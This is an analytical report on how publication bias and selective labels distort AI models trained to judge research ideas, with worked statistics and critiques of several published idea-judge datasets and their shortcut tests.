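Let x be an idea's description and p(x) the true chance that an idea with that description works. Let s₁(x) be the chance that the idea reaches print if it works, and s₀(x) the chance that it reaches print if it fails. Of all the ideas with description x, a share p(x) × s₁(x) become published successes and a share (1 − p(x)) × s₀(x) become published failures. Dividing one share by the other gives the odds of success among published ideas. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.)

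published odds = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × [s₁(x) / s₀(x)]

The published odds are the true odds multiplied by the selection ratio. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

published log-odds = true log-odds + log[s₁(x) / s₀(x)]

A model that fits the published data perfectly learns the left-hand side. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) derives the same formula for a filter that statisticians apply on purpose. When a dataset has thousands of negative examples for every positive one, they discard most of the negatives to save computing time, fit a model to the remaining data, and subtract the logarithm of the ratio. They can do this because they set the ratio themselves, but nobody sets or records the ratio for publication.

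Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas and 200 work. They publish 60% of the successes and 6% of the failures, a selection ratio of 10. The literature then contains 120 successes and 48 failures, so 71% of published ideas work, compared with 20% of all ideas tried. Publishing less at the same selection ratio wouldn't change the published success rate. If researchers published 6% of successes and 0.6% of failures, the literature would be a tenth of the size, but 71% of its ideas would still work.

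| True chance of success | Published success rate, ratio 3 | Published success rate, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% |

Franco and colleagues found that strong results from survey experiments were about three times as likely to be published as null results. Even this mild filter makes an unlikely idea look more than twice as likely to succeed as it really is.

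The formula assumes that papers report their results correctly, and the distortion can be much larger when they don't. In the antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues traced, missing trials alone would have multiplied the odds of success by 2.5. But 11 of the 14 unsuccessful trials that were published were reported as successes, so the odds rose about 15-fold. If companies had published and reported trials of a useless class of drugs in the same way, 11 of every 14 published trials would still have reported success.

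Chauhan proposes the null result gap, which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share of those same hypotheses that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares to be 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 points. The gap captures wrong published results but not unpublished failures, because both shares count only published hypotheses. In the example of the 1,000 ideas, the gap would be zero because every published result is correct, yet a judge trained on those results would overrate the average idea by 51 points.

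### When the ranking survives and when it reverses

A judge that overrates every idea can still rank ideas correctly. If the selection ratio is the same for all ideas, the filter adds the same amount to each idea's log-odds of success, so the order stays the same. An agent that only needs the best of 15 candidates would still pick the same one. The order also survives if the ratio rises with the true chance of success, because the filter then widens the gaps between their log-odds. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proves a version of this for data in which the clearest positive cases are the most likely to be labeled.

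Selective publication can reverse the ranking of two types of ideas when it favors successes more strongly for the weaker type. Suppose type A ideas work 30% of the time and have a selection ratio of 2, while type B ideas work 20% of the time and have a selection ratio of 10. Among published results, type A ideas work 46% of the time and type B ideas 71%. A judge trained on this literature will prefer type B.

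The order can reverse with much less than a fivefold difference in selection ratios. Type A's true odds are about 1.7 times type B's, so B's ratio only has to be more than 1.7 times A's. If B worked only 5% of the time, its ratio would have to be more than eight times A's. So the filter is mostly a problem for comparing ideas of similar quality, and a judge can probably still tell a good idea from a terrible one.

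It is an open question whether selection ratios differ this much between kinds of machine learning idea, but there are reasons to expect some difference. A team has more reason to write up a failed project that took a year than a failed tweak that took an afternoon. The economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues also thought null results were even harder to publish when experts had expected a large effect. If journals do behave that way, ideas that sound promising have higher selection ratios, and a judge will learn to overrate them. But a survey of economists is only weak evidence about machine learning.

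Even a constant ratio preserves the order only if the model is flexible enough to learn the true pattern. Fithian and Hastie give a hypothetical case in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. When a simple model with a single oatmeal effect for everyone is fitted to the whole population, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When the same model is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates a factor of 0.44, so oatmeal seems to protect people. Selecting the sample this way changed which group most influenced the fit. A language model is far more flexible, but with a few thousand training pairs it also has to simplify.

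### Inflated effect sizes

Selective publication also inflates the size of published improvements. Suppose an idea has a true effect of 0.2, and each study measures it with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.2. An estimate counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.392. About 17% of studies will exceed that threshold, because their errors push the estimate upwards. If only those studies are published, the published estimates average about 0.5.

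Gelman and Carlin, in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor (here 2.5) the exaggeration ratio. It depends on a study's power, the chance that it will detect the effect. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the ratio at about 2.9 for a study with the median power of 13%. Studies with more power can also exaggerate effects. In *Why the Published Literature Contains Overestimates of Effect Sizes*, two investigators run the same experiment with 50% power, and only one gets a significant result. That investigator's estimate is too high and the other's is too low, but only the high one is publishable.

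For a judge, the more serious problem may be that very different ideas end up looking alike. With the same standard error and the same bar as before:

| True effect | Share of studies that reach print | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 0.65 |

A worthless idea with published results looks nearly as good as one with a real effect of 0.2. The ideas still rank in the correct order, but only because all the studies are equally precise. If researchers test the idea with an effect of 0.4 more precisely, with a standard error of 0.05, its published estimates will average 0.40, and it will rank below the idea with an effect of 0.2, whose noisier published estimates average 0.50.

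*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that a stricter significance threshold reduces power and may therefore increase exaggeration. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the average published estimate from 0.50 to 0.64. If a result only has to beat the baseline, as is common in machine learning, the average falls to 0.26, but half of all worthless ideas also beat it.

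### Poor ideas that nobody tries

Researchers also drop most proposals that look hopeless before testing them, so those proposals never produce results to publish. The judge's training data then cover only a narrow band of quality, which statisticians call a restricted range.

Researchers' selection of which ideas to try harms the judge in a different way. If they choose using only the information in the description, then tried ideas with a given description succeed at the same rate as all ideas with that description would. The judge can still learn the right probabilities for the kinds of ideas researchers try, but it has less to learn from. Suppose an idea's technical soundness has a correlation of 0.5 with its results, and researchers try only the soundest tenth of ideas. In a simple model with normal distributions, the correlation among the ideas they try is about 0.23. Soundness still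 has the same effect on results, but it explains about 5% of the variation instead of 25%, so a judge needs more data to learn that effect.

The judge has to extrapolate when an idea falls outside the range that published papers cover. If every experienced researcher avoids a certain mistake, the data contain no examples of how that mistake affects a result. This matters more when the ideas come from an AI system, which may propose things that no experienced researcher would try.

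Researchers also often know things that the description leaves out, such as the results of a quick pilot or news that a colleague's attempt went badly. If they use this knowledge to choose what to try, the filter depends on whether the idea works, and the success rate shifts as in the selection formula.

### When both ideas come from the same paper

Pairing ideas from the same paper, as Wen and colleagues did, is sensible but doesn't remove the publication filter. When a pair consists of the authors' own idea and a baseline, success means the authors' idea won. With a true success rate of 20% and a selection ratio of 10, the authors' idea wins 71% of the published pairs. If authors never published a loss, their idea would win every published pair, so the label would only show which idea was theirs.

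Some literatures are close to that extreme. In McGreivy and Hakim's review of equation solvers, a rule that always picks the new method would agree with 93% of the articles without any information about how the methods work.

A judge could follow such a rule using clues in the text. The authors' idea will often be the newer one, with the longer and more specific description. Shuffling the two ideas makes "A" and "B" equally common as answers, so the dataset looks balanced, but the clues remain. They stop being useful when both ideas are new proposals, since neither is an established baseline. A judge that still favours the more elaborate description may pick the worse idea. Including pairs of baselines, or pairs of variants by the same authors, should weaken the shortcut. However, authors who try several variants have an obvious reason to present the best-scoring one as their method.

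### Why a filtered test set rewards the bias

A short proof shows why held-back examples can't expose the bias when they have passed through the same filter as the training examples. Let q be the success rate among published ideas with a given description, and let f be the judge's forecast. A common way to score forecasts is squared error, which is (1 − f)² if the idea works and f² if it fails. The average error on published ideas with this description is

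q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast f affects only the term (f − q)², so a judge scores best by forecasting q, the published success rate. A judge that forecasts the true chance p gets an extra error of (p − q)², which grows as publication bias moves q further from p.

In the example of 1,000 ideas, a judge that knows nothing about individual ideas can forecast either the published rate or the true one:

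| Forecast for every idea | Average error on the 168 published ideas | Average error on all 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The 71% judge also looks perfectly calibrated on the test set. A larger test set would only confirm this with more precision.

The same thing happens with pairwise accuracy. Suppose each pair has one idea of type A and one of type B, and exactly one of the two works. B is the one that works in 74% of pairs drawn from published ideas, but in only 37% of pairs drawn from all the ideas tried. A judge that always picks B would therefore score 74% on a test built from published ideas but do worse than chance in use.

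Medical researchers have for decades called a version of this problem verification bias. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test for a disease, often the ones who already look ill. A study limited to those patients can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It also cites more recent work in which evaluating a clinical model only on patients with known outcomes substantially distorted its apparent performance. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out more generally that selectively labeled data can't determine a model's average error over the whole population without further assumptions.

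### The same problem in other fields

Labour economists want to know what people with a given education could earn, but they observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people are more likely to take a job if it pays well. In 1979 James Heckman proposed a two-step correction. The economist first estimates each person's chance of working, then adds a term to the wage equation for the unobserved advantages that a worker with that chance probably has. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) point out in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that the method depends on assuming linear relationships and normal distributions. Manski (1988) explains in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* why some assumption is necessary. The observed wages reveal only the sum of the true relationship and the effect of selection, and many pairs of functions have the same sum.

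Computer scientists call a similar problem selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them, so nobody can check an algorithm's predictions about defendants who stayed in jail.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same obstacle from work on small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, but there were no such records when the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused, because the loan was never made. Similarly, developers of idea judges can check a judge's low rating of an idea that somebody tried and published, but not its high rating of an idea that everybody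 passed over. D'Amour explains that evaluators can still bound the system's performance, but the bounds widen with the share of cases that the system would accept and people refused. So the more often a judge favors ideas that researchers passed over, the less existing records can show about whether it is right.

Researchers often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such standard adjustments often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything the experts knew. Past decisions can leave some cases with no outcomes at all. If every researcher agrees that a kind of idea is hopeless, there are no results to give extra weight to.

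Some datasets contain only positive labels. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database. The database lists proteins that belong, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't. They considered training a model to separate listed proteins from all the others, although some of the others also belong. They proved that if every protein that belongs has the same chance c of being listed, the model's scores equal the true probabilities of belonging multiplied by c. The scores then rank the proteins correctly, and dividing them by c gives the true probabilities.

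An idea judge trained with published successes as positives and everything else as negatives would underrate ideas. In the example, it would learn a success rate of 12% (120 of 1,000) when the true rate is 20%. Elkan and Noto also note that the base rate is impossible to determine when the positive and unlabelled examples come from separate collections. A developer who combined successes from papers with a batch of AI-generated proposals would have this problem.

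Publication bias is harder to deal with than any of these problems, because the missing cases are usually invisible. Economists know the education of people without jobs, courts know whom they kept in jail, and biologists can look up proteins that aren't in the database. An idea that failed and was never published typically leaves no public description, so developers can't even count the missing cases.

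### What published results cannot settle

Very different histories can produce exactly the same literature. Each row below ends with 120 published successes and 48 published failures:

| Ideas tried | Ideas that worked | Share of successes published | Share of failures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 200 (71%) | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 60% | 6% |
| 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 60% | 1.3% |

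Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions or outside data, the true chance of success given a description can be recovered only if, among ideas with that description, success is unrelated to whether an idea enters the sample. If the two are related, more of the same data or a better technique won't help. If selection depends only on the outcome, the ratio between the odds of success for two kinds of idea can still be recovered. This is why a constant selection ratio leaves the ranking intact. But the published results can't show whether the selection ratio is constant.

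Knowing how many cases are missing would help a little. Manski showed how to calculate the widest possible range for a yes-or-no outcome by assuming first that all the missing cases failed and then that they all succeeded. He applied this to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men and six months later found 64 of them, of whom 21 had homes. The share of all 106 with homes was therefore between 20% and 59%. For the 1,000 ideas, with 120 known successes and 832 unpublished results, the same calculation gives a range of 12% to 95%. The width of the range equals the share of cases that are missing, so the method is least useful when the largest share of results is unpublished. It gives no useful range if nobody knows how many ideas researchers tried.

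Outside information about outcomes is far more valuable. If developers knew that 20% of all attempts succeed and saw that 71% of published attempts do, they could calculate a selection ratio of 10 and use it to correct all of the judge's probabilities, provided that the ratio is the same for every idea. A fairly small sample would be enough to estimate the base rate. If someone picked 100 attempts at random, recorded every result and found 20 successes, the base rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%.

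Developers couldn't detect a reversal between types A and B from that single number, because it averages over both. They would need unfiltered outcomes for each type. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 20% success rate at the usual significance threshold, they would need about 290 attempts of each type. At 65 chip-hours per experiment, the average in the collection by Wang and colleagues, that one comparison would take nearly 38,000 chip-hours.

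## Judges trained on reported experimental results

The two best-documented judges of this kind both score 77% on their own test sets. Wen and colleagues took their labels from results tables in conference papers, while Mule and colleagues, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took theirs from public leaderboards. Both teams took care to keep the judge from seeing the answers. But a crude rule like "pick the newer idea" might also score well on data like these, and if it does, the 77% is much weaker evidence that the judges can evaluate ideas.

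### From conference papers to labels

Wen and colleagues started with recent papers from ten large conferences on machine learning, language, vision and robotics. They used a language model to discard papers that were not empirical, such as those about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. Papers that rethink a topic often re-test established methods, so this step probably removed some comparisons in which those methods lost.

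Another language model then extracted each paper's goal, the ideas it compared and their scores. Papers tend to describe their own idea at length and its rivals briefly, sometimes unfairly, so Wen and colleagues summarised each rival from the paper that introduced it. Otherwise, the length of a description could have revealed whose idea it was. But they dropped any rival whose paper they could not find. The simplest baselines, such as asking a model a question with no special technique, often have no paper to cite, so the comparisons may leave out many of them.

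Because both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, one team chose the benchmarks and tuned both methods, and usually one of the ideas was its own. Each pair needed results on at least three benchmarks, and the average test pair had 3.4. Counting wins across benchmarks reduces the noise from any single one but can't correct for a biased choice of benchmarks. If a team reports only the three benchmarks its method won, that method will win 3–0.

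To prevent memorisation, every test pair had to include an idea published after June 1, 2024. Most of the rival ideas in a paper from late 2024 are older than that, so the qualifying pairs will mostly compare the paper's own idea with an older rival. Because authors have the strongest interest in the outcome of these comparisons, the date requirement may have increased bias in the test set.

Finally, 16 students checked whether the label on each test example matched the original paper, but not whether the paper was right. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. They also removed comparisons with an unfair set-up, including "ceiling" baselines, which mark an upper limit and are among the few rows of a results table where the authors' idea normally loses. They removed "floor" baselines too, which the authors' idea normally beats. This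 left 1,585 test pairs, plus 6,000 unchecked pairs for training.

### From leaderboards to labels

Mule and colleagues started with 1,918 leaderboards for language tasks from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from papers. They copied the site's records shortly before it shut down. The leaderboards include only ideas with reported scores, so they omit ideas that teams tried and abandoned.

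Most of their pairs combine ideas from different papers, so no single team controls both sides of the comparison. But the two entries may also differ in model size, training data or tuning, which is why Wen and colleagues compared only ideas from the same paper. On a leaderboard for common-sense questions, for example, an idea may win only because it was tested with a bigger model.

The team put the scores on each leaderboard on a common scale and kept pairs that were about one, two or three standard deviations apart. It dropped everything closer than 0.8 standard deviations. This makes the labels more trustworthy, because extra tuning or a lucky seed rarely reverses a large gap. But many real research decisions are close calls, which the test excludes. The final dataset has 11,488 pairs, 869 of them for testing.

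A language model wrote the idea descriptions, with instructions to leave out results, names and years. The team checked the test descriptions by hand and repaired or removed the ones that were incorrect (about 8%) or incomplete (about 4%).

In both datasets, the descriptions come from finished papers, so the judge learns from each idea as it stood after its inventors had dropped whatever didn't work. Someone using the judge to choose experiments would instead give it a plan that nobody has tried yet.

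### How to read the scores

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Both teams therefore show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the right idea both times. Under this rule, guessing at random each time scores 25%, and always picking the first idea scores 0%. A judge that picks the same idea in both orders, but without regard to quality, scores 50%. So a score near 50% may be no better than chance or well above it, depending on how consistent the judge is.

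Wen and colleagues combined a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a search tool that finds and summarises related papers from before the cutoff. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 52% to 77%. When the model was tested on 600 pairs without fine-tuning, the search tool raised accuracy from 42% to 53% if it summarised whole papers, but lowered it to 39% if it used only abstracts. The retrieved papers passed through the same publication filter as the labels, so the filter affects both the judge's training data and the evidence it retrieves.

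Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model that had no special training for the task. Much of the gain came from consistency. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in both orders for 29% of pairs and was right on 69% of those. After training, it was consistent on 94% of pairs and right on 82% of those. The pairs it answered consistently before training may have been easier, but the 20% score clearly understates the untrained model's ability.

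The comparison with human experts leaves it uncertain whether the judge is more accurate. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, and took a majority vote on 45 pairs. The experts got 22 right (48.9%) and the judge got 29 (64.4%). The 95% intervals are about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the judge, so they overlap considerably.

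But the experts' poor result counts against the simplest version of the worry, which is that a judge can reliably win by picking the new method over the established one. People who know a field can often tell which is which, so experts who followed that rule should have done better than chance if it worked. Perhaps they tried to judge the ideas on their merits instead, or perhaps the rule did not work on these 45 pairs.

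### What picking the newer idea would score

According to counts published by Mule and colleagues, the newer idea won 55% of their test pairs, the older idea won 21%, and both ideas came from the same year in the other 23%. A rule that always picks the newer idea, and guesses when the years are the same, would score 67%, provided it guesses the same idea when the two are shown in reverse order. Among pairs from different years, it would score 72%.

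| Gap between the two ideas | Test pairs | Always pick the newer idea | Trained judge | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 standard deviation | 494 | 64% | 71% | 62% |
| About 2 standard deviations | 284 | 68% | 86% | 61% |
| About 3 standard deviations | 91 | 84% | 85% | 56% |
| All | 869 | 67% | 77% | 61% |

The rule beats GPT-5 at every level. For the largest gaps, which should be the easiest to predict, it does about as well as the trained judge. The trained judge's 16-point lead over GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that it understands research better. It may instead have learned patterns in leaderboard results that GPT-5 was not taught.

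The trained judge has still learned more than dates. It was right in 70% of the pairs that the older idea won, where the date rule would always be wrong, and in 65% of the same-year pairs, where the rule can't pick a winner. The 65% is probably the best guide to how accurate the judge would be for a lab choosing between two new proposals, since neither would be older. It comes from about 200 pairs, each with a clear winner.

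The rule's score on Wen and colleagues' data is unknown. They split their test set by whether the newer idea had won and reported the judge's accuracy in each group, but they did not report the size of each group or how often a paper's own idea won.

*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examined papers from another area of machine learning, which propose new ways to choose a model's input variables. The new method's win rate against its rivals ranged from 33% to 100%, and was generally higher in papers with fewer datasets and fewer rivals. This range is too wide to indicate how often the paper's own idea wins in Wen and colleagues' test set. If that rate were near 77%, always picking the paper's own idea would match their judge's accuracy.

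### Tests for shortcuts

Wen and colleagues tested for shortcuts. Their best evidence against them is the recency test, in which accuracy was similar whether the newer idea had won, the older idea had won, or the two had appeared within three months of each other. A judge that relied heavily on dates would be much more accurate when the newer idea had won than when the older one had, so this result rules out heavy reliance on dates.

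But the newer idea in a pair isn't always the paper's own. Some pairs may consist of two of its rivals, one of them recent. Good accuracy when the older idea wins could come partly from such pairs, so it wouldn't show how well the judge does when a paper's own idea loses. Splitting the test set by whose idea won would measure that directly.

Wen and colleagues also argue that the dataset has no trivial shortcut, because fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data raised its accuracy only from 45% to 54%. This is good evidence against obvious shortcuts such as length, but weaker evidence against shortcuts that require knowledge of the field. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ends in September 2021, so it would not cover many of the established methods in these pairs, and the model could not tell which idea was the new one. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because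 its training data includes more recent research. That would help a judge recognise the baseline as well as reason about an idea.

In the length test, the judge slightly favored longer descriptions but could still identify long, ineffective ideas. In another test, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous labs to the losing ideas, and accuracy held up. This second result doesn't show much, because the training descriptions probably contained few lab names, so the judge had little opportunity to learn to favor ideas that had them.

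The most ambitious check used a language model to look for shortcuts that nobody had thought of. The model received five pairs at a time, split into the ideas the judge preferred and those it rejected, and described how the two groups differed. Repeating this 500 times produced 500 candidate features, such as "more mathematically complex". For each feature, the team compared the judge's accuracy on pairs where the winner had more of that feature with its accuracy on the rest.

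The team tested 289 of these features. On average, the judge was right in 81% of pairs where the winner had more of the feature and in 69% of the other pairs. Some gap is reasonable, since a feature that makes ideas work better should influence a good judge. The team flagged 34 features for which accuracy on the other pairs fell below 62%. For example, the judge tended to prefer complex or specialised ideas. It passed the test for preferring entirely new ideas over incremental ones.

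The other 211 features never reached this stage. Wen and colleagues discarded any feature that fewer than 25% or more than 75% of winners had. The upper limit is a problem because the most useful shortcut would be a feature that nearly all winners share. A feature that identified the winner in 77% of pairs would match the judge's score, but Wen and colleagues' procedure would have discarded it. A shortage of test pairs doesn't explain the limit, because a feature shared by 90% of winners would still leave about 160 pairs. Wen and colleagues don't report how many features were over the limit, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out reliance on spurious features.

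Mule and colleagues found a clear recency effect in their own judge, which was 17.5 points more accurate on pairs where the newer idea had won than on other pairs. They argue that this is not a defect, because the judge has learned something true about scientific progress, namely that newer methods tend to beat older ones. They are right about predicting leaderboards. But a new method that fails to improve on the old ones is less likely to get an entry, so leaderboards make progress look more dependable than it is.

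They also trained versions of the judge to explain their choices, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One version's explanations became shorter and shorter during training, and some were eventually little more than a claim that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The team doesn't report how often this happened, and a model's stated reason may not be what drove its choice. Still, a description can easily reveal an idea's age, for example by mentioning a type of neural network that was popular for only a few years. Another version stopped giving explanations and still scored 73%.

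### New fields and other datasets

Mule and colleagues also tested their judges on 705 pairs from leaderboards outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. All entries dated from 2024 or later. The version that scored 77% on the original test scored 46% here, the same as GPT-5, and the best version scored 49%.

Under the strict scoring rule, 46% is slightly better than guessing. The judge gave consistent answers for about 80% of these pairs, and a guesser with that consistency would score 40%. Among its consistent answers, the judge was right roughly 57% of the time. The change of field may not be the only reason for the drop, because this test also included the close calls that the original one left out.

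The judges did better on the test data from Wen and colleagues, where the best version scored 67.5% without any training on those data. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for the untrained GPT-4.1 system, although the fine-tuned system's 77% is the more demanding standard. The result is encouraging because the two teams built their datasets differently. But both datasets come from published research, so a preference for whatever looks like a paper's new contribution would carry over from one to the other, as real insight would.

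### Thirty-three unpublished ideas

The smallest test is the only one that publication bias could hardly have affected. It uses ideas that researchers carried out for Si and colleagues. Participants chose a topic and then received an idea at random, so they couldn't pick the ones that looked promising. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. One of the other 23 stopped because the idea was too vague, and the rest stopped for personal reasons. Everyone who finished had to write a short paper, whatever the result, so almost no results went unreported because they were disappointing.

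Other kinds of selection could still occur. Participants could change details of the experiments, and ten of the changes were to the baseline. One reviewer complained that a project had compared its method "only with the simplest baselines". But the participants had not invented the ideas, and their pay did not depend on the results, so they had less reason than most authors to favour the new method.

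Wen and colleagues took 35 of these projects, paired each new idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. Their judge got 21 right, or 63.6%. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which is consistent with both guessing and the 77% that the judge scored on published work. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. A study would need roughly 100 pairs to have a good chance of telling 64% from 50%, which is more than 10,000 hours of work at 103 hours per idea.

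The judge's 63.6% is hard to interpret, partly because of the sample size and partly because neither Wen and colleagues nor the main text of Si and colleagues' paper reports how many of the 33 pairs the baseline won. If the new idea won 21 pairs, a judge that always picked the new idea would also score 63.6%. If the baseline won 21, always picking the new idea would score only 36%, and the judge must often have recognised ideas that would fail.

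Some evidence suggests that the baselines did well. Reviewers who had seen the experiments rated the projects' effectiveness below five out of ten on average, and one noted that a method did not markedly improve on a basic prompt. If the baselines did win most of the pairs, the judge's score of 63.6% is better than it seems, because a judge strongly biased towards new ideas would have scored lower. But an idea that only narrowly beat its baseline could also have received a low effectiveness rating.

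Comparing how many pairs the new idea won with how many times the judge picked it would settle much of this. For example, if the new idea won 15 times and the judge picked it 25 times, the judge would clearly be too optimistic, even with 21 correct answers.

### Later systems and their labels

In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues wrote that the best results on research ideas still came from models fine-tuned on past outcomes. Several other systems from 2026 learn from program runs instead of papers, but they judge something narrower than a research idea. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a machine learning program and a description of its data, then predict the final score or error message, along with its confidence in the prediction. On 17 tasks, a research agent that used these predictions to screen candidate programs performed up to 22% better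 on average than the same agent without them, and spent less time on real runs. A program that crashes leaves an error message, so the model can learn from failures that no paper would report.

Records of real runs can still be incomplete. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments proposed by AI systems and human experts. The model receives the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same run with their scores. The dataset leaves out experiments that a monitor rejected or that the AI programmer marked as failed. A model could therefore do well on this test even if it can't predict which experiments would never produce a score.

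## Judges trained on citations, acceptances and expert preferences

Benchmark scores exist only in fields where researchers compete on shared tests. But every paper has a citation count and most journals are informally ranked, so developers can use these measures to label ideas in fields without benchmarks, such as pure mathematics or sociology. These labels reflect how a paper was received rather than whether its idea worked.

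### Predicting the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge on pairs of papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. They drew the pairs from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024, and kept a pair if the more cited paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the difference was at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. Of the 720,341 pairs, 83% are from physics and about 10% from computer science.

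The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. In training, the model writes several chains of reasoning for each pair, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that end in the right answer more likely. In one published example, the judge correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on synthetic training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms would stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it has little to do with whether either method works.

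The best version was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training. As with the judges trained on benchmark results, an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the papers swapped places. The test pairs were easier than the training pairs, since one paper had to have at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training and beat the trained judge by four points in computer science, but it may have memorized which of these older papers became famous. Memorization can't fully explain the trained judge's accuracy, because that judge scored 83.1% on pairs from 2025 and its gains held up on papers published after the underlying model's release.

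Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judge had only learned to recognize famous labs or fashionable topics. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. This is good evidence against the simplest shortcuts, although the team acknowledges that the controls can't remove every bias. Neither control accounts for differences in results, since a professor can post two papers on similar topics and report an impressive gain in only one.

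The judge also picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. But those pairs matched papers from roughly the top and bottom tenths of submissions, with a typical gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge could do well on such pairs and still be of little use for choosing between two decent papers. The judge was 86.3% accurate at predicting which paper attracted more attention online, which suggests that it partly learned what gets noticed.

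### Predicting the journal

Abstracts usually state results, so Scientific Judge is not strictly an idea judge. Gong and colleagues came closer by reducing each article to its research question and theory, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Their models placed each summary in one of four journal tiers, where guessing would score 25%. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

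In management, the best model scored 59.2% on 120 pitches. The team also had 48 journal editors and editorial board members rate the pitches, with about three rating each one. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote wasn't tied. A group of 174 junior researchers did about as well as the editors.

This comparison doesn't show that the model recognises good ideas better than editors do. The model had trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers, and the test measured agreement with the same kind of label. Editors also normally see the whole paper, and the results left out of the pitches may have got an article into a top journal.

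The four-tier test also makes models without fine-tuning look worse than they are. Eleven leading models averaged only 31.1% in management, but they often put most articles into one or two tiers, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% into a single tier. When GPT-4.1 compared two pitches at a time, it was right 76.0% of the time without fine-tuning and 84.3% with it. So it could already rank pitches fairly well, and much of what fine-tuning added was probably knowledge of where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. Those boundaries change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer data, and it predicted the top tier about 50% too often.

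Removing the results from a pitch doesn't remove their influence on the label, because the journal's editors and reviewers saw the results before accepting the article. If top journals prefer positive findings, the model will learn to score questions on a mix of how much they matter and how likely they are to produce positive findings.

### Do reviewers and citations agree?

Reviewers' scores and acceptance decisions are available sooner than citations, but they measure something different. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.15 between scores and citation rates among 4,920 accepted ICLR papers, and about 0.1 at NeurIPS, another large conference. Accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens the correlation. But *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared 8,586 accepted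 ICLR papers with 13,716 rejected ones and found no difference in disruptiveness, as measured by citation patterns.

Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. In a small sample, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between human review scores and citations. It also ranked five ways of using language models as reviewers by how well they predicted human review scores, citations and acceptance. The ranking differed for each target, so a developer's choice of label partly determines which judge looks best.

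Authors may know things that reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML, a machine learning conference, predicted citations better than review scores did. The rankings also identified the most cited papers, which the review scores failed to do.

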